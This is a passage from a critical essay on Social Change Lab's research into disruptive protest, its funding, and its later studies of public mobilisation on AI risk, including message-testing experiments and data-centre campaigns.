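The Lab had advance notice of a protest campaign that would make a suitable test. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. This time Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same people twice. 1,741 people answered just before the campaign, and 1,415 of them answered again in the week or so after it. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate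 Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) presents the results in *Nature Sustainability*.

Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, and identification with it rose from 3.98 to 4.06. These rises could have had many causes, but they were larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.14 points more identification (p = 0.004) and 0.09 points more support (p = 0.007).

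Those effects are small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if the coefficients are in scale points, awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the rise in each measure. The Lab headlined a 2.6 percentage point rise in the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth, "equivalent to 1.75 million people". That figure again includes children, and most of the rise may have been unrelated to the M25 protests.

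The UN climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and is the obvious alternative explanation. Social Change Lab argued that the summit could not explain its result, because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people who happened to follow the news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about both groups.

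The measure of awareness was also poor. After a reader questioned the finding that 92% of people had heard of Just Stop Oil, Ozden disclosed that around 60% had claimed to know an organisation that the Lab had made up. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones corrects for exaggeration that stays constant, but not for exaggeration that changes over time. Describing the two groups one after the other may itself have made Friends of the Earth look more moderate.

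The estimated effect on support for climate policy was slightly negative, at −0.05 points for each point of awareness, but not significant (p = 0.19). There were hints of polarisation, with support for climate policy falling among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth and rising among those who felt a strong one. Although Friends of the Earth gained approval, awareness did not make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for the group.

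### Backfire at the Grand National

The Lab's clearest evidence of backfire came from a protest by Ozden's old organisation, Animal Rebellion, which had renamed itself Animal Rising. On 15 April 2023 the group got onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. The researchers surveyed 1,997 people before the protest and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*.

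The protest was highly successful by the group's own measures of attention. Rogers, Özden and colleagues counted more than 400 articles mentioning it in a single day and over 60 interviews with its spokespeople. Donations and sign-ups for future actions jumped. People who had heard more about the protest said they had thought more about animal welfare that week.

But they had become less sympathetic. The more people had heard, the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals or should change how it treats animals used for entertainment. Their views of vegans also worsened. Animal Rising had told the Lab that it wanted to shift several of these attitudes. The negative effect was limited to people who already had unfavourable views, while the small group with very favourable views became more favourable. Rogers and colleagues concluded that the immediate effect on public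 opinion was negative overall.

The Lab ran a follow-up survey six months later, with 1,356 respondents according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. People who had heard more about the protest no longer had worse attitudes, according to Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*. A separate sample was more favourable to animals than the public had been before the race. The Lab suggested that anger at the protesters had faded while their message had sunk in, though it acknowledged the improvement could have had other causes.

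It was less careful about the backlash, saying that initial hostility does "not translate to lasting backfire effects". One protest and one follow-up cannot support so general a claim, and the problem with non-significant results in the April 2022 poll applies here too. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* later found short-term harm again, this time also to people's willingness to act for animals, and relied on the Grand National follow-up to suggest that the harm would pass. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* also said the negative effects might be temporary, but found too little evidence to conclude that protests reliably improve public opinion in the long term.

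### What other researchers think

The contrast between the oil depot and racehorse protests matches what movement scholars told the Lab in 2023. The Lab surveyed 120 scholars, using questions designed with Ruud Wouters, whose experiments on Belgian politicians Ozden had cited in 2021 (Social Change Lab, *Expert survey on social movements and protest*). According to Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of them thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccines.

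The scholars ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, ahead of media coverage and ambitious goals. About 90% thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at the government were at least somewhat effective. They ranked the ability to grow quickly after outside events first among organisational factors and decentralised decision-making last. They saw infighting and unclear political objectives as the main internal threats.

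These are informed opinions, but people who devote their careers to social movements may be inclined to think that movements matter. Several also disliked being asked to generalise. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave the same rating to every intermediate goal on the list, from public awareness to business support, arguing that each one's value depends entirely on the situation.

Later experiments on disruption have had mixed results. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme protests lowered support for the activists but, compared with moderate protests, raised concern about climate change and the intention to act on it. These findings are more favorable to disruptive groups than the Lab's own polls.

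*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports contrary results from a French experiment in which 8,001 people responded to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who saw the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These declines were larger when the action was more extreme. Seeing the extreme actions did not increase support for the moderate climate group.

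The French experiment is the most serious challenge to the M25 study. Its sample was more than five times as large, and the experimenters decided who saw which protest, so a climate summit or an interest in the news cannot explain the result. Like other survey experiments, it cannot reproduce weeks of real coverage, but anyone who claims that blocking a motorway helps moderate groups now has to explain why this did not happen in France.

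Peaceful mass protest carries less risk, but its effects on opinion are also small. The Climate Emergency Fund cites Brehm and Gruhl's finding that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about climate change in the fortnight after a protest. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) found that Germans who learned during an election campaign how many thousands had marched came to think the movement more effective, but did not change their environmental attitudes or voting intentions.

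## Reaching activists and funders, and the move into AI, 2022 to 2026

On the EA Forum, Ozden had presented a neglected cause, estimated its cost-effectiveness and listed many reasons to doubt the estimate. Readers there were used to that kind of argument, and some checked his calculations. The Lab also wanted to reach activists, donors and journalists, and mostly gave them shorter material.

The Commons Library, an online collection of material for campaigners, introduces the Lab's work on successful movements with the words "Nonviolence and numbers matter". This leaves out the Lab's third factor, a favourable political context, which is partly a matter of luck. The omission makes sense as practical advice, because campaigners can stay peaceful and try to draw a bigger crowd but can't control their luck. It also makes success seem to depend more on technique than the Lab thought it did.

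On the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, Ozden talked openly about groups that rejected the Lab's unfavourable findings. Faunalytics, which summarises research for animal advocates, wrote up both surveys on the Grand National protest. This gave the people most likely to repeat the tactic access to the Lab's clearest evidence that it could backfire.

In the Morning Star, a socialist daily, Sinclair's interview *James Ozden* was subtitled "research for the revolution" and presented the Lab's work as both informing the strategy of the movement around XR and drawing on it. A donor would expect more distance from a group that was meant to find out whether XR had been worth funding. Vox was more careful. According to InfluenceWatch, it reported in November 2022 that XR and the Sunrise Movement "may have cost-effectively helped to win policy changes".

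In May 2023, Ozden and Cathy Rogers, a researcher at the Lab, wrote a paper for donors called *How philanthropists can support social movements – and why they must*. According to InfluenceWatch, they argued that most money goes to large organisations such as Greenpeace, although smaller activist groups are better at drawing attention to an issue. Their examples included a 2% rise in the Democratic vote share after the Black Lives Matter protests and a 10% rise in climate concern after XR's. Both movements were huge, so they are weak evidence for the small groups that the paper wanted donors to support, and 10% is the top of the range the Lab had found for shifts in opinion. Ozden had hesitated to recommend any group at all a year earlier, but the "must" in the title shows no sign of that doubt.

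### "Up to 18 times"

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Coco Gauff Won. So Did Climate-Change Protestors* (2023) appeared in September, just after XR protesters had stopped a US Open semi-final for 49 minutes. It was written by Margaret Klein Salamon, the executive director of the Climate Emergency Fund, which raises money for disruptive climate protest. Salamon wrote that Ozden, in an earlier article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, had put XR ahead of the Clean Air Task Force "by up to 18 times". InfluenceWatch also mistakenly reports that Ozden himself claimed in the Chronicle that XR had a higher return on investment than the task force.

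The figure of eighteen matches the top of the range that a reader of the Lab's 2022 report had quoted. At the bottom of that range, XR is only a fifth as good as CATF. "Up to" is accurate, and a careful donor would guess that there was a lower number too, but could not tell from the wording that it favours CATF.

Salamon mentioned Ozden's role in XR's strategy and said that it showed the need for more objective research. Salamon also acknowledged that the effects of disruption are indirect and hard to quantify, then recommended the Lab to donors as a group that publishes "research showing the efficacy of movements". That description covers the Lab's favourable results but omits the backfire the Lab had measured at the Grand National five months earlier.

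Ozden is not responsible for Salamon's wording, but he had made the simplification easy by titling his April 2022 article "Protest Movements Could Be More Effective Than the Best Charities". The "could" is an important qualification. InfluenceWatch dropped both it and the figure of 18, and simply claimed that XR had the higher return. Salamon, who supports disruptive protest, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative critic of it, had both made the Lab's result sound more certain, presumably for opposite reasons.

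### Ozden's second thoughts

Ozden has been more critical of movements in his newsletter, *Understanding Social Change*. In December 2023 he argued that a committed minority of 25%, far above the 3.5% in XR's old slogan, is probably not enough to tip a society into change. In March 2024 he wrote about why activists might ignore evidence and how they could better judge disruptive tactics. That November he argued that grassroots campaigns should care more about winning and less about being bold. In March 2025 he published "Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements", on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's existing beliefs.

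The essay on history is relevant to the historical examples that supporters of protest often cite. Salamon's article, for instance, lists women's suffrage, civil rights and action on AIDS as causes that disruption advanced. Someone who dislikes disruption could list disruptive movements that lost, or credit the same victories to lawyers and lobbyists. Ozden's own 2021 case study was of a movement he already knew had done well, as his critics pointed out at the time.

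Ozden's preference for winning fits his earlier estimate of XR's benefits better than his earlier advice to donors. Most of the benefit in that estimate came from council declarations, which a majority of local councillors could pass in an evening. The government never came near to accepting XR's bold national demand for net zero by 2025. But Ozden had also defended hits-based giving. A donor could follow both pieces of advice by backing long shots that make winnable demands. But a donor who took the 2024 essay seriously would look first at a new group's chances of getting what it asks for, which Ozden had said little about in 2021.

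The essay on ignored evidence qualifies the Lab's theory of change more than the case for protest, because research helps movements only if activists change tactics when the results are bad. Ozden has not withdrawn the claim that protest can be highly effective, but he is now more specific about how people fool themselves when they try to show it.

### New directors, new money

Ozden stopped running the Lab in September 2023 and became an adviser. Mabli Jones, previously deputy director of the charity Asylum Matters, succeeded him. By the end of 2025 the director was Sam Nadel, who had been head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam. Both successors came from established charities, unlike Ozden, who came from direct action. According to InfluenceWatch, Ozden joined Mobius, a family philanthropy, as its director of philanthropy. He was still making grants for Mobius in December 2025, according to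 Nadel in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

Nadel's document is a grant application on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund. It was open for donations in early December 2025 and due to close on 19 December. Nadel reported in it that the Lab had raised around $240,000 in the previous 12 months, two and a half times the total of the two EAIF grants. The named funders were the craigslist Charitable Fund, Red Panda Paw, the Brian Mercer Trust, the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, Phauna, Project Slingshot and Changing Ideas. Some of the money was for general costs and some for particular projects on AI safety, climate and animal rights. Nadel did not give the size of each grant.

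The EAIF is not on the list. In 2022 the Lab depended heavily on it, and the EAIF, which wanted to know whether protest deserved a place among EA's priorities, could have lost interest if the answer was no. The Lab now has a wider group of funders and depends less on any one of them. One is the Climate Emergency Fund, which has already decided that disruptive protest works and asks other donors for money on that basis. The Lab has published findings that such a funder would not welcome, including the Grand National surveys, so there is no particular reason to think that the money has changed its results. But the funding is still a conflict of interest, and it is relevant when the Lab reports positive findings about climate protest.

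Nadel also wrote that the Lab had "influenced hundreds of thousands of dollars in movement funding decisions". To break even by the test applied to its first grant, the Lab would now have to move $240,000 every year to groups that do twice as much good per dollar. Nadel's figure seems to cover the Lab's whole history, and "influenced" may include donors who would have given anyway. The Lab has therefore probably not covered its cost through its influence on donations alone, unless the groups it favours do much more than twice as much good per dollar. This comparison excludes whatever movements gained by choosing better tactics, which nobody has measured.

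### Where is the AI safety movement?

In 2022 the Lab had hardly any protests about existential risks to study. By 2025 small groups were protesting against AI companies. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), which Ozden did not co-write, examined what these groups and other critics of AI had built. According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, it found that the response to AI was small, mostly in the Global North, and divided between people worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and people worried about extinction.

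They concluded that most advocacy had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The journalist Alys Key quoted that passage in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in Transformer in November 2025. She gave a good deal of evidence that advocacy was insider-focused, as people worried about AI had taken jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. "Slow-moving" is harder to defend, because insiders helped to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024, all within about two years. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act. These reversals are a better argument for public pressure than slowness is, because governments can more easily drop a rule that few voters care about.

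The Lab also suggested that social movements "may be particularly well-suited to respond" to AI because AI develops quickly and unpredictably. But the British abolitionists, Key's own example of a successful movement, took twenty years to get from their first committee to the Act that banned the slave trade, though one of the AI protest organisers admired them for changing minds so fast.

Other people doubted that a mass movement would help at all. The writer Anton Leicht expected slogans to take it over and bad proposals to follow. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works in AI, said that safety specialists and other critics of AI already disagree about, for example, the water use of data centres. Rogers told Transformer that specialists underestimate what the public can understand, but thought the fear of polarisation was more reasonable. Rogers also raised a problem that the Lab's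 climate research does not solve. Climate groups can disagree about tactics because they all want to limit warming. Screenwriters striking over their contracts and researchers afraid of superintelligence share no such goal, and Rogers wasn't sure that they could find one.

The Lab wrote a simpler account for activists in the magazine Waging Nonviolence in June 2025. *Where is the AI safety movement?* lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. AI was short of nearly all of them. Most people enjoyed using chatbots. There had been no disaster comparable to Chernobyl, which mobilised opponents of nuclear power, and no leader like Greta Thunberg. News coverage had moved on from the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI. The technology industry had far more money than its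 critics. Some governments were putting pressure on the industry, but its lobbyists were strong.

Three months after Ozden's essay on confirmation bias came out, the Lab wrote that these ingredients "consistently determine" whether a movement takes off. This is a stronger claim than any in its 2022 reports, and the article supports it with movements that did take off. Testing it would require looking for movements that had all five ingredients and still failed.

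Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind on 28 February 2026, up from a few dozen at a similar protest the previous summer. One of the organisers was Pull the Plug, a new group co-founded by Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded XR. The group has adopted XR's demand for citizens' assemblies.

### What makes people act

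The Manifund project was about what Nadel called the "mobilization gap". In polls, most people say they worry about AI and want more regulation, but very few of them act. Nadel proposed to show people messages about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction, and measure whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. About 1,600 participants, apparently in each of Britain and the United States, would be divided among eight conditions, or about 200 per condition. Nadel also planned 20 to 30 interviews and a comparison with past movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

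The experiment's budget was $52,750, of which 70% was for six months of a researcher's salary and $13,175 was for participants. If it raised only $25,000, the Lab would run the experiment in one country. Nobody had pledged anything with 15 days left to raise the money.

The Lab ran an experiment anyway, with a larger sample than Nadel had proposed for Britain. In *The data center fight is going global*, written with two co-authors for Waging Nonviolence, Rogers (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the Lab tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. It is unclear who paid for the trial. Arguments about AI's effects on the environment increased people's willingness to act the most. Job losses, which people mention most often unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was.

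An EA Forum post by a technology founder new to the field, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives more of the numbers. The participants were British adults, and the Lab registered its plan in advance. On an index of willingness to act, the argument about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, with the strongest argument set at 100, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

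If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each, and a gap of less than seven percentage points between two groups' signing rates could easily be chance. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle. The finding about anger is weaker still, because the Lab could randomly assign what people read but not how angry it made them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a separate experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people. As in the Lab's study, extinction did worst, and this held in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best, which differed from the Lab's results. The Lab had not tested harm to children as a separate argument, although child safety came up more in people's open answers during the week of a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Together, the two studies, which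 used different samples and texts, suggest that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the public to act. Neither provides strong evidence for which argument campaigners should use instead.

Rogers and the article's co-authors firmly advised climate organisers and their funders to look at data centres. They cite a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built nearby, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. A data centre also needs planning permission and a water permit, so residents can put pressure on a particular official. This advice is sensible for people who want to stop data centres, but it may be less useful to people who want laws on dangerous AI systems, because a data centre blocked in one town can be built in the next. The petition in the trial partly addresses that concern, since it asked for regulation of AI in general.

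According to the Forum post, events had confirmed the trial's findings. The London march drew 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania got over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

In March 2026 Transformer reported, in one sentence, that new Lab research had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. It gave no sample size, question or percentage, and did not say whether the result came from the trial of 11 arguments. This result and the Lab's other finding could both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because seeing a threat is different from acting on it. The march is a small example. It took place in the week of a public fight between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which Transformer's reporter expected everyone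 to bring up, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it and talked about data centres and water instead.

### Telling people that protest works

The Lab's newest study shows the same split between opinion and action with much better documentation. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 British adults. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust funded the study. Each participant read either an unrelated text or one that presented protest as a right under threat, described unfair punishment, gave examples of protest working, warned that the new police powers could be used against any cause, or accused companies of using the courts to shut protest down. The researchers wrote more than 30 texts for each approach so that the result would not depend on one wording.

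All five approaches improved attitudes to protest rights. The text about companies improved them most, mainly by making people angry. The examples of successful protests improved attitudes least but prompted the most action, and they were the only texts that led more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP. Slogans such as "Protest is not a crime", which campaigners use most, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did.

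Clicks rose by two percentage points, or roughly a dozen people in a group of about 580. The Lab calls the effects small in absolute terms and notes that a two-point rise among a million readers would be 20,000 people, provided the effect holds up outside a paid survey.

It advises campaigners to lead with local victories, such as a library or a hospital's emergency department that protesters kept open. This is the Lab's most practical advice so far, but it fits poorly with the Lab's original job. In the study, 73% of people thought that protest rarely or never makes a difference, and the Lab's own 2022 report had said that most protest movements achieve little. Stories of local victories can be true, but people who hear only about successes will overestimate what protest achieves.
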